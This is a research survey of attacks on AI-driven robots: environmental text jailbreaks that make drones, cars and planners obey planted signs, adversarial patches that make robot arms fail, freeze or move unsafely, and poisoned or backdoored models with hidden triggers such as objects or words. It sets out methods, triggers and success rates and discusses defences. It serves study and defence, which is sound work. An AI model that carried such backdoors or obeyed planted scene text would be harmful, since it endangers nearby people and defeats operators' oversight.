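An attacker who can't speak to a robot may still be able to influence it by putting up a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who know a vehicle's task and its planner's instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand, but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The researchers used GPT-4o and InternVL 2.5, a smaller open model that can run on a local computer.

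In the first task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs in simulated images. One roof was empty, and the other was crowded and had the attacker's sign on it. The second task used DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model a series of questions about photographs of real streets. The researchers added signs to the photographs to make the system choose a dangerous action, such as driving on while people were crossing. The third task used CloudTrack, which helps a drone find a vehicle from a description. The drone was looking for a particular city's police car, and the attacker had put text on a civilian car.

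They designed each sign using one set of images and tested it on new ones. They also printed signs for a small robotic car in a university corridor, with another vehicle blocking its way. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | Model | New images, no sign | Images used to design the sign | New images with the sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 73% | 71% |
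| Drone landing | InternVL | 22% | 66% | 52% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33% | 55% | 51% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 15% | 93% | 67% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | – | 88% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | – | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4% | – | 93% |
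| Robotic car, sign to one side | InternVL | 17% | – | 42% |

The signs worked about as well on GPT-4o with new images as with the old ones, so an attacker would not need to know exactly what the camera will see. InternVL's errors in the driving task were partly due to its own unreliability. It chose the attacker's answer a third of the time without a sign, and adding one raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

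UC Santa Cruz's article about the research, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives a slightly lower figure for drone landing, 68.1 per cent, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

The researchers also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight, with the view changing as the drone moved. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous roof in 92 per cent of runs when there was one. In separate tests, artificial rain made little difference to GPT-4o's landing decisions, and signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English could also mislead it. An attacker could therefore use a language that few people nearby can read.

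The tests with the robotic car are the best evidence that these signs work in the physical world, because the paper, the lighting and the camera's distortion were all real. But the car was small and drove indoors, and the researchers varied its surroundings and photographed them with its camera. Those conditions are very different from what a delivery van meets in traffic. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so a current model may give different results.

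Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, call this kind of attack an indirect environmental jailbreak. Their automated method, SHAWSHANK, writes short harmful instructions and suggests where to put them in a room. They tested it on six models in simulated homes, with 3,957 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4o judge whether the resulting plans were harmful. In a second version of the attack, they tried to stop the robot from doing legitimate work, for example by making its safety checks treat an ordinary task as dangerous.

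| Model | Harmful plans | Ordinary tasks planned successfully | The same, with disruptive text in the scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 75% | 60% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 56% | 25% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5 | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 22% | 14% |

Claude 3.5 appears the safest, but it completed only 22 per cent of ordinary tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to poor planning. Qwen3-VL appears the least safe partly because the attackers developed their text on a related Qwen model. Disruptive text affected the two best planners the most. This could matter to a business even if nobody gets hurt, because text that makes warehouse robots refuse to work causes a classic denial of service without the attacker having to jam anything.

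When the researchers gave a planner plain harmful requests, the attack succeeded 29 per cent of the time. When they put the same words in the scene, the rate rose to 57 per cent. Safety training may have taught the model to be suspicious of users' requests but not of text in the scene. Under the researchers' definition of a jailbreak, however, the user has given no instruction, so the text had no other task to compete with. CHAI's signs faced a harder test because they had to override an existing task.

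These results are weaker evidence than CHAI's about attacks in the physical world, because Li, Kang and colleagues added the text digitally to simulated images and left tests on real robots to future work.

In a 2026 test, Samarakoon and colleagues found that a second model check comparing the robot's plan with the original command substantially reduces attacks through text in the scene. But a checker that looks at the same scene may read the same text. TrySee, for example, uses one model both to plan and to judge from camera images whether the plan worked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that misleading log lines shown beside camera images influence models that judge a robot's progress, but it found no study that tested such a judge against text in the scene.

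### How a sign differs from a patch

A misleading sign, unlike a patch, can work on a model that reads everything correctly. In one test with the robotic car, GPT-4o identified the obstacle, read the sign and noted that going forward could cause a collision. It then instructed the car to go forward and gave the sign as its reason. In one of the street scenes, it ignored a real stop sign and followed the attacker's sign to turn left.

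Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional patch in the landing task. A patch covering 5.5 per cent of the image, enough to hide most of the landing area, raised the attacker's success rate from 0 to 10 per cent. One covering 64 per cent raised it to 40 per cent, but a patch that size would be noticed. They think step-by-step reasoning made the model harder to fool, because the patch targeted only its final answer. These results aren't directly comparable with those for the signs, because the patch test used a different model, LLaVA 1.6.

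CHAI gives some support to the possibility, discussed with the delivery robot's sign, that better vision would help the attacker. Burbano and colleagues suggest that their signs transferred better to GPT-4o than to InternVL because GPT-4o is better at reading text.

The distinction between signs and patches isn't perfectly clean, because part of a sign's effect also depends on quirks of the model that have nothing to do with meaning. For GPT-4o in the landing task, well-chosen words succeeded 26 per cent of the time in plain colours and 73 per cent in carefully chosen colours. A person who could read both versions would hardly trust one three times as much as the other. According to UC Santa Cruz, the researchers don't know why appearance matters so much. Word choice still mattered more, since optimised colours with poor wording succeeded only 6 per cent of the time.

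CHAI's signs also included both commands and false claims. In the driving task they gave commands, and a car that drives at an obstacle because of such a sign is obeying someone with no authority over it. The text in the drone tasks was meant to deceive, by labeling a roof as safe in the flight simulation and by making a civilian car look like a police car in the tracking task.

### People obey fake signs too

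Misleading text in the scene may not seem like a new threat, because similar tricks work on people. Drivers follow temporary road signs without asking who put them up, and a stranger in a high-visibility vest can redirect traffic. If a fake detour sign would fool most drivers, it seems unfair to call a robot insecure for following it.

The first difference is that an attacker can practise on a robot's model. Anyone with access to the same model can privately test hundreds of signs until one works, which nobody could do with a particular lorry driver. That sign may then work on every robot that uses the model. It may fail on robots that use a different model, since SHAWSHANK's success ranged from 75 per cent on Qwen3-VL to 21 per cent on Claude 3.5. Someone also has to put up each sign, so the attack spreads much more slowly than malware.

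Most drivers who believed a fake detour sign would still use their judgement and not follow it into a crowd. GPT-4o's behaviour with the robotic car suggests that it lacked this judgement, since it had already noted the danger. But people have followed satnav directions into rivers, and the CHAI experiments didn't show the same signs to people, so it's hard to say how much worse the models were. Newer models may also weigh such dangers better, although Sun's results with bleach and ammonia are not encouraging.

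The last difference is that a driver knows from context that a road worker with a sign has some authority and graffiti has none, and can ask somebody if in doubt. A robot without this knowledge could ignore all written orders, but then it would also ignore the road worker's sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works only where everyone with authority is known in advance, which rules out public streets and disaster zones.

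This approach is more likely to work in a warehouse, where the operator can decide that orders come only from the fleet server. That rule would protect the robot from a sign that gives orders, but not from one that falsely says an aisle is clear. To guard against the false sign, the robot has to look down the aisle before driving into it.

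## Experiments on models that output robot movements

Unlike the planners in the last set of experiments, a vision-language-action model outputs the robot's movements directly, so there is no written plan to check first. Suppose the warehouse also has a robot arm at a packing station, and a worker tells it to put a bottle in a box. Several times a second, the model outputs a few numbers that specify the arm's next movement, until the bottle is in the box.

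### From images to movements

Most of these models have three parts, which Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write as

A = f(Eᵥ(v), Eₜ(t))

The visual encoder Eᵥ cuts the camera image v into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers that summarises what it shows. The language encoder Eₜ likewise converts each piece of the instruction t into a list of numbers. The language model f uses both sets of numbers to produce the action A.

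An action is usually a small change of position. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) represents it with four numbers: how far the gripper should move along each of three axes, and whether it should be open or closed. OpenVLA, an open research model from 2024, produces seven numbers as tokens, the units in which a language model writes text. If an arm can move up to 10 mm forward or backward in one step, and its designer divides that range into 200 equal intervals, token 150 means 5 mm forward and token 160 means 6 mm. Picking a movement is the same kind of operation as picking the next word, so attacks on language models need little change to work on models like this. π0, another model used in many of these tests, generates smooth continuous movements instead.

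The command "move 5 mm forward" is the same whether the arm is reaching for the bottle or for a worker's hand. A program can still check the command against a speed limit or a forbidden zone, and such filters stop some unsafe motions, but a single step doesn't show the purpose of the movement. Some designs put a slower planner above a small, fast movement model so that the plan can still be checked. Checking the worker's instruction doesn't help against an attacker who alters the image, because the instruction is genuine.

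### How a 1-millimetre error grows

Each action starts from the gripper's current position, so small errors add up even when no single step looks odd. An attack that adds 1 mm to every step, at 10 steps a second, puts the gripper 10 cm off course after 10 seconds if nothing corrects it.

Normally the camera would correct it. Suppose the model sees that the gripper has strayed by e millimetres and takes back a fifth of that error at each step:

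e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + 1

The error stops growing at 5 mm, where the correction cancels the bias. An error of this size is enough to make the robot miss a USB socket, but not to make it hit someone standing half a metre away.

This correction works only if the model uses new images often enough. Some models issue several steps at once, which roboticists call action chunking. With 20 steps in a chunk, the arm moves for two seconds before the model uses a new image, and the error grows by 2 cm in that time.

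The image also has to be right. If a patch makes the model misjudge the gripper's position by 30 mm, the correction aims at the wrong place:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.2(e(t) − 30) + 1

The error now settles at 35 mm. If the false offset grows along with the true error, no error appears in the model's input and the full 10 cm drift returns. The arm's joint sensors still report the gripper's true position, but that helps only if another source provides the positions of the bottle and the worker. An alarm on the residual also fails to trigger, because the arm goes exactly where the model sends it.

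Feedback can also work against the attacker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *FreezeVLA* that a wrong movement often shifts the camera's view, and an altered image that worked from one viewpoint may fail from the next. A patch that stays in the scene therefore has to work from many viewpoints.

### Patches that make tasks fail

The first patch attacks on OpenVLA, from 2024, required access to the whole model, but Xu and colleagues' attack, EDPA, requires access only to the encoders. It generates a patch that changes the visual encoder's output as much as possible and breaks the match between the picture and the instruction. The attacker never specifies a movement, so the method doesn't depend on the type of robot.

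Xu and colleagues tested it on LIBERO, which has four groups of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. The patch covered about 5 per cent of the image. The table shows the arm's average failure rate across the four groups.

| Model | No patch | Patch of random noise | EDPA patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π0 | 15% | 19% | 46% |

A patch of meaningless noise nearly doubled OpenVLA's failures, so part of the damage comes from the model's poor handling of unfamiliar input. Failure rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the group with the longest tasks, π0 failed 41 per cent of the time even without a patch.

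OpenVLA-OFT and π0 use a second camera on the robot arm's wrist. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view made these models more robust, although the models differ in other ways too. The researchers put a separate patch in each camera's view because they couldn't calculate how a single patch would look from both cameras at once. An attacker using one printed patch on a real robot would face the same problem.

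The finished patches looked rather like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, because the arm takes up much of every training image.

An attacker often won't have any part of the target model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, therefore designed patches on OpenVLA and tried them on other models. Their argument for why this can work starts from the image features, the numbers that the encoder produces. Suppose a patch changes OpenVLA's features by Δz and the target's by Δg. If a linear map roughly converts one model's features into the other's, then

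‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any change, and ε limits how much the part that the map misses can vary. For closely related models ε is small, so a big change in one forces a big change in the other. For unrelated models ε can be larger than σ‖Δz‖, and the formula then guarantees nothing.

The patch reduced success far more on OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, than on π0, which has a different architecture and different training data. The success rate fell from 98 to 6 per cent for an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four groups of tasks, and from 97 to 44 per cent for models trained on one group each. π0's success rate fell only from 92 to 86 per cent, or 24 more failures in 400 runs. EDPA, which had access to π0's own encoders, raised π0's failure rate by 31 percentage points.

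Lu and colleagues use the word "physical" for patches that they designed on a version of OpenVLA trained with recordings of real robots, but they tested those patches in the simulator. These patches were weaker, leaving the first OpenVLA-OFT model with a success rate of 40 per cent instead of 6. Against the versions trained on one group each, increasing the size of such a patch from 3 to 10 per cent of the image lowered the success rate from 80 to 21 per cent.

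Lu and colleagues also tested a patch on a real robot arm, with three tasks and three repetitions, and the arm failed every time. This suggests that the effect survives printing and real lighting, but there were too few trials to estimate a failure rate.

### Text that can reach any movement

An attacker can also corrupt the other input, the instruction. According to Ma and colleagues, Jones and colleagues adapted a chatbot jailbreak that searches automatically for a string of characters to add to a request. They found that text supplied at the start of a run could give an attacker access to the robot's full range of actions. The text didn't have to make sense, so a filter that looks for harmful requests would miss it, though one that looks for gibberish might catch it.

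Altered instruction text has an advantage over a patch because the model processes the instruction again with every new image, while a patch can go out of view when the arm moves. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that the effect of a text attack applied once at the start can persist as the robot's observations change. The paper treats altered text as a closed-loop control problem, in which each movement affects the next image and so the next movement.

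That is also why an attacker who can produce every movement still doesn't fully control the robot. The arm might need to make a hundred suitable movements in the right order to carry a knife towards a person, and text that produces "5 mm left" in one scene may produce something else once the arm has moved. The attacker also has to get the text into the instruction. A worker would probably notice a string of random characters on a screen, but it might go undetected on a fleet server that passes orders from one program to another.

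### Robots that stop responding

The FreezeVLA attack makes a robot stop rather than move wrongly. It slightly alters the camera image so that the model chooses a token that halts the robot. OpenVLA has a token that means "do nothing". In Wang and colleagues' tests, SpatialVLA and π0 stopped when they produced the marker that ends a sequence of movements.

The attacker doesn't know what the worker will ask for, so the method alters each image to work against 20 instructions at once. It repeatedly replaces words in the instructions with synonyms to find the wordings that best resist freezing, then adjusts the image until it freezes the model with those wordings too. The table shows how often the altered images froze each model.

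| Model | Random noise | Image prepared with one instruction | FreezeVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 8% | 17% | 95% |
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20% | 73% |
| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 60% |

The method changed each pixel by at most 4 levels on a scale of 255. On SpatialVLA, a change of 1 level almost never worked, while 8 levels worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

These percentages are shares of images from the LIBERO datasets, so they don't measure how long a robot would stay frozen. Wang and colleagues expect the effect to last because a stationary arm keeps the camera's view still, but they didn't test this on a real robot. Their attacker also had to know the whole model and change the image after the camera recorded it.

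Anyone who can do that could simply block the video, which is ordinary denial of service. But an operator would readily recognize a lost video feed as a fault, whereas a frozen arm looks as if it has finished or is waiting for work. Wang and colleagues argue that the freeze could therefore escape safety monitors and delay human help. This is plausible, but a timer that raises an alarm when an unfinished task makes no progress, which is an old remedy, might be enough.

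The danger of freezing depends on the machine. Stopping is usually the safe response for a packing arm, and Huang and colleagues say that a stalled robot may not be a safety violation. Wang and colleagues consider surgery and moving vehicles, where a sudden stop can hurt someone.

### Objects with altered shapes

An attacker could also change the object that the robot handles. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail. The program bends a 3D model of an object, such as a screwdriver, and a simulated robot tries to handle the bent object from many starting positions. The program keeps the shapes that cause the most failures and bends them further. It uses only the outcome of each attempt, so it requires no information about how the robot's software works.

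On a real arm, these shapes reduced success from 90 per cent to as little as 22.5 per cent. Some failures were mechanical; for example, a reshaped USB plug turned in the gripper when it touched the socket. Retraining on the altered shapes brought success back to as much as 90 per cent.

Goel and colleagues tested a program that predicts where to grip an object, and controllers for inserting plugs and opening drawers. None of these was a vision-language-action model, so the results show only that learned manipulation can be fragile in this way. The method is awkward as an attack because the attacker has to make the altered objects and get them to the robot. A supplier could do it, and a worn or badly moulded part could cause the same failure by accident. The method is probably more useful to manufacturers as a test.

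### Failed tasks and unsafe movements

Both patch experiments counted failed tasks. An arm that hovers above the table and an arm that knocks the bottle into a worker's face both count as failures, so a failure rate of 100 per cent doesn't measure how many people would have been hurt or whether the attacker controlled the arm. Ma and colleagues separate four outcomes: the robot links an instruction to the wrong thing, moves unsafely, does nothing, or does what the attacker wants.

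Huang and colleagues measured unsafe movement directly, using limits from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work close to people. According to Yeke and colleagues, this specification extends ISO 10218, the basic safety standard for industrial robots, to shared workspaces. Both documents were written for traditional automation, but physical hazards such as sharp tools remain when a neural network controls the robot.

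| Category | Limit | Example of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | A gripper with a dangerous tool keeps a minimum distance from people | A knife comes too close to someone |
| Dangerous | The gripper and the objects around it stay below set speeds | A cup of hot tea moves too fast near a person |
| Risky | The robot touches nothing on a forbidden list | The arm hits a wall or a machine |

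The attack used a second model, trained to choose, frame by frame, which way to push the arm to cause harm. It then altered the camera images so that the robot's own model would output the pushed movement. The experiments covered nine simulated tasks, with 20 test sequences each, on two models called ACT and Baku. Averaged over both models, the attack broke the limit in 72 per cent of runs on the critical tasks, 52 per cent on the dangerous ones and 50 per cent on the risky ones. The paper's introduction gives 52, 67 and 50 per cent, which doesn't match its task-by-task results.

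Two of those tasks show that counting task failures can misrank attacks by how often they cause violations. When Baku put an apple on a plate, the attack made the robot exceed the speed limit or release its gripper wrongly in 70 per cent of runs, yet the model's success rate fell by only a fifth. When ACT placed a cup on a plate, the attack reduced its success rate to zero but caused a violation in only 20 per cent of runs.

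The attacker doesn't need to alter every image. In one task, altering about one frame in three caused a violation every time, the same rate as altering all of them. The model evidently didn't recover during the unaltered frames, even though they showed the true scene.

Huang and colleagues also used a real arm holding a knife and told it to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. But they had applied the attack to recorded sequences and then replayed the resulting movements on the arm. The trials show that the movements are physically possible, but they don't test whether the attack would keep working if the robot were responding live to a person stepping back.

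ACT and Baku have between 10 million and 100 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion for OpenVLA, so the violation rates may not hold for larger models. The measures can still be used on larger models, and they could be applied to the patch attacks to find out how many of the failures were dangerous.

### Access to the model

Huang and colleagues list three places where an attacker could alter the images: inside a camera from an untrustworthy supplier, in the robot's memory, or on the way to a cloud server that runs the model. All three require a classic breach of a supply chain, a computer or a network, and FreezeVLA depends on the same kind of access. Encryption can protect images sent to the cloud. A printed patch works without such a breach, so it departs further from the older threat models, although tests of it on real robots are limited.

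Attacks are also harder when the attacker lacks knowledge of the model. Huang and colleagues' attack on ACT succeeded 50 per cent of the time when they had ACT itself, but only 10 per cent when they used a substitute model they had trained. The weak transfer of attacks from OpenVLA to π0 is further evidence of this.

These are research models that anyone can download, and OpenVLA and π0 date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current commercial robots. Yeke and colleagues' 2026 test did include a commercial model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but did not require it to produce movements. Keeping a model secret makes these attacks harder, but it gives less protection if the manufacturer made the model by retraining a public one. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, failed almost completely against a patch designed on OpenVLA.

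## Experiments on poisoned training and hidden triggers

An operator who retrains a public model may also inherit behaviour that someone hid in it. Suppose the warehouse downloads a model for its packing arm, and an attacker has trained that model to drop whatever the arm is holding when a blue mug is on the table. The arm packs well for months, then drops an item when a visitor puts down a blue mug.

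### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker needs the least access when only contributing training data. Robot models learn from demonstrations, recordings of a person steering an arm through a task. If some demonstrations show a mug on the table and the arm doing something other than the task, the model learns to do the task normally but to do the other thing when it sees a mug. An attacker who fine-tunes a model (trains a finished model further for a particular job) can also choose how it learns, and one who publishes a model for others to download controls everything in it.

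An attacker can also change a planner's output without altering its trained weights. Planners often receive a few worked examples with each request, and a planted example can change the plan. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack of this kind that needs no fine-tuning. The operator can remove it by deleting the example, but a backdoor in the weights can't be removed this way.

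In either case, the attacker wants a model f′ with two properties:

f′(x) = the normal action, for nearly every ordinary input x

f′(x ⊕ τ) = the attacker's action

Here x ⊕ τ is the input x with the trigger τ added. An ordinary acceptance test checks only the first property. If the trigger appears by chance in one run out of 5,000, a test of 1,000 runs has an 82 per cent chance of missing it (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). If the trigger is a made-up word, the test will almost certainly miss it.

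### Tampered weights and tampered firmware

A backdoored model resembles firmware (the built-in software of a device such as a motor controller) that an attacker has tampered with before delivery. In this classic supply-chain attack, the operator installs the tampered software. Manufacturers sign firmware so that operators can check that they have the file the manufacturer released. Signing works equally well for model weights and would reveal that a file had been swapped on a download server, but it would not reveal poisoned training data, because the developer would unknowingly train on that data and sign the resulting model.

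A signature doesn't prove that firmware is safe either, since an intruder on the build computer can get malicious code signed. But engineers can disassemble and read suspicious firmware, which they can't do with a model's weights. If they have the source code, they can also rebuild the firmware and compare the two versions, whereas an operator rarely has the data and computing power to repeat a model's training.

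### Trigger words in a household robot's plan

Robots that share a central language model can adapt it to their own work with a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers placed in front of each request. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University hid a backdoor in the soft prompt and left the central model unchanged. The attacker must either supply the training examples or have access to the tuning, and someone must later get a trigger word into a request to the robot to activate the backdoor.

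The researchers tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 5,000 household examples for training. For each of two trigger words, they added the word to 10 per cent of the examples and replaced the plans in those examples with one to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. The attack success rate was between 97.3 and 100 per cent, but this measure gives partial credit, so a plan that picks up the knife and harms nobody scores two thirds. Even at the lowest score, at least 92 per cent of the plans must have contained all three steps.

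Without a trigger word, between 99.4 and 100 per cent of the plans were free of harmful steps. The researchers also tested whether the plans worked by running six ordinary tasks in a simulated home with five of the models. On average, every model did slightly better with the backdoor than without it, but results on individual tasks sometimes changed greatly. Llama-2's success rate at using a computer fell from 97 to about 62 per cent, while its success rate at watching TV rose from 5 to 51 per cent. An operator might notice the drop, but would probably blame poor training.

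A backdoor is easier to notice when its trigger words have not been optimised. When the researchers used ten unoptimised trigger words, other words set off the malicious plan up to 72 per cent of the time. Optimising the triggers reduced this to 2.5 per cent. An acceptance test that included unfamiliar words would therefore probably catch only a backdoor with unoptimised triggers.

The researchers also ran the attack on a real robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. This demonstration showed that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it gave no success rate. They did not test any defences against the attack or any proprietary models.

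### Checking the plan before the robot acts

Several of the same researchers also developed a defence called PROTEA (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model to judge a robot's plan. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then goes through the plan one action at a time, updating a record of the room after each. The record should help the judge detect harm spread over several steps, such as pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup to a table and later serving coffee in it.

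For the test, they made malicious versions of 750 ordinary household plans by inserting harmful behaviours from a list of 91. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless actions separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. In the table, recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

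| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

PROTEA made these three judges worse, because they raised more false alarms and caught hardly any more attacks. When they looked at one action at a time, they flagged a robot for merely walking towards a bin. PROTEA did help three weaker judges. When they read the whole plan at once, Phi-4 and Mixtral caught only about half of the malicious plans, and LLaMA 3.3 caught 79 per cent. Checking the plans step by step raised their recall substantially, even in the hardest cases.

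False alarms would matter more in a real home than in this test, because malicious plans would be much rarer. Suppose a judge catches 95 per cent of malicious plans and wrongly flags 7 per cent of harmless ones. If half of all plans are malicious, 93 per cent of its alarms are correct. If one plan in 10,000 is malicious, it raises about 700 false alarms for every correct one. The owner would soon switch it off.

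PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the robot knows the true state of the room. If an operator gets the planner and the judge from the same supplier, both may be untrustworthy. The researchers wrote the harmful behaviours themselves, so the results don't show how well PROTEA would catch plans from a model with the MuTRAP backdoor. The knife plan would probably be easy to catch, since its harmful steps come one after another.

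### Driving and household decisions

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, studied an attacker who fine-tunes a language model for driving or housework and publishes it online. Operators adopt it because it performs well. The framework, called BALD, offers three ways to set off the backdoor:

- **A word in the request.** The attacker needs access to the running system to insert it.
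- **A scene.** The attacker puts an object, such as a grey bin, in front of the car and needs no access to its software.
- **An entry in a knowledge database that the model consults.** The entry is accurate but contains a trigger word, and the model retrieves it when a matching scene comes up. The attacker needs limited access to the database.

The table gives the range of attack success rates for GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 on driving decisions. The last row shows an older attack that only plants bad examples in the prompt.

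| Trigger | Simulated lane changes | Descriptions of street scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | 100% | 100% |
| Scene | 74–100% | 36–86% |
| Database entry | 95–100% | 36% |
| Planted examples only | 6–48% | 10–26% |

The database attack did badly on the street scenes because the model usually didn't retrieve the poisoned entry. The attack worked every time the model did retrieve it. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 65 per cent for scene triggers but omits PaLM2's 36 per cent on the street scenes.

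Scene triggers need no access at run time, but they are harder to hide. Similar but harmless scenes set off the backdoor in 2 to 42 per cent of cases. On ordinary lane changes, GPT-3.5 with this backdoor made the right decision 78 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data. The general model scored 69 per cent, so an operator who had only that model for comparison would still see an improvement.

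In a simulated home, the scene trigger was any task that took the robot into the kitchen, and the robot then put a knife on the bed in 85 per cent of trials. The street tests measured decisions about written descriptions, so they don't show how often a car would crash. All three models are also several generations old.

### Objects that trigger a robot arm

In vision-language-action models, the trigger can be an object on the table. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has full access to the model and controls its training, such as a company hired to train it. The attacker first trains the image-processing part until a trigger drastically changes its output. The similarity between the outputs with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means identical direction. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the model on clean data.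 The rest never learns to handle the altered output, so the arm moves incorrectly when the trigger appears.

A backdoored OpenVLA model with a red mug as its trigger completed 95 to 100 per cent of simulated tasks when the mug was absent and at most 5 per cent when it was present. With the mug present, the arm started normally and then gradually drifted off course. The attacker could make the task fail but could not choose what the arm did instead.

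The GoBA attack has a specific goal and requires far less access. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who adds demonstrations to a public dataset and knows nothing about the model. In the poisoned demonstrations, which made up 10 per cent of the training data, a person steers the simulated arm to pick up a box with a toxic warning label and put it on the right side of the table. The results table shows averages over the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

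| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, clean training | Ordinary tasks completed, poisoned training | Box present: tried the attacker's task and failed | Box present: completed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 94% | 95% | 3% | 97% |
| OpenVLA | 77% | 80% | 37% | 58% |

When the box was present, both models failed the user's task about 99 per cent of the time or more, so the failure rate alone would have hidden the difference between them. The colour of the trigger object affected the result a lot, and its size very little. *TMT* (2026) shows a GoBA run in which the arm approaches, grasps and carries the box coherently, so a monitor that checks for jerky movements would not flag this run.

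Ma and colleagues describe GoBA as validated in physical manipulation, but the success rates in the table come from a simulator. TrojanRobot, an attack from 2024, was demonstrated on a real robot arm. In one demonstration, someone told the arm to put rubbish in a bin, and a CD on the table made it try to put the bin in the rubbish. Zhou and colleagues explain in the GoBA paper that TrojanRobot inserts an extra module in front of the robot's visual encoder, so the attacker must be able to modify the system. Of these attacks, TrojanRobot is the most similar to tampered firmware, and an engineer might find the extra module by comparing the installed components with the approved list.

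*State Backdoor* (2026) uses a particular state of the robot, rather than an object, as the trigger. Training the model to move randomly in that state worked poorly in real-world settings and severely damaged its normal behaviour, so the attack trains it to reverse every movement instead.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Operators often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own recordings, which might remove a planted backdoor. Studies disagree on whether this works against BadVLA. *BadVLA* reports that when researchers planted the backdoor during training on one group of tasks and then retrained the model on others, attack success still averaged 91 to 98 per cent. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted the same kind of backdoor in a base model and found that clean fine-tuning cut its success to 32 per cent on OpenVLA. The set-ups differed,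 and the second group was comparing BadVLA with its own attack, so neither result can safely be generalised to other models.

The researchers designed their own attack, INFUSE, to survive clean fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a clean model for several jobs and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the arm's joints. They then trained the backdoor into the stable parts only. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for one spread over the whole model and 11 per cent for one in the parts that change most.

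INFUSE also reached 80 per cent on a real arm, measured relative to the arm's success rate without the trigger. The backdoored arm completed only 28 per cent of its tasks without the trigger and 5 per cent with it. Like the results for patches, these figures measure only whether the arm failed its tasks.

Retraining can similarly weaken a backdoor in a language-model planner, but an operator can't rely on it to remove the backdoor. Jiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small clean dataset reduced the success rate of a BALD word trigger from 100 to 58 per cent.

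### How realistic the attacker is

Most of these attacks require access at two different times, once during training and again when the robot is working.

| Attack | Access before delivery | Access at run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuTRAP | Training examples or soft-prompt tuning | A word in the request |
| BALD | Fine-tuning of a model that the victim downloads | The request, the scene or the knowledge database |
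| BadVLA | The whole training process | An object or patch in view |
| GoBA | Some of the training data | An object in view |
| TrojanRobot | The robot's perception software | An object in view |
| INFUSE | The base model before its release | An object in view |

*TRAP* (2026), which attacks the same models at run time with a patch, argues that a patch is more realistic because it requires no access to training. This is a fair objection to BadVLA and INFUSE, where the attacker has to be the developer, an insider, a contractor, or someone who persuades operators to download an altered copy of the model. The objection is weaker against GoBA, where the attacker only has to contribute to a dataset.

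According to *DETOUR* (2026), developers commonly reuse pretrained object detectors because training from scratch is so expensive. The BadVLA and INFUSE papers likewise describe fine-tuning released robot models as frequent or common, but none of the three papers counts the operators who do it. Their claims fit what researchers do with open models but are less informative about factories, where a company may buy a finished robot without knowing which model it contains.

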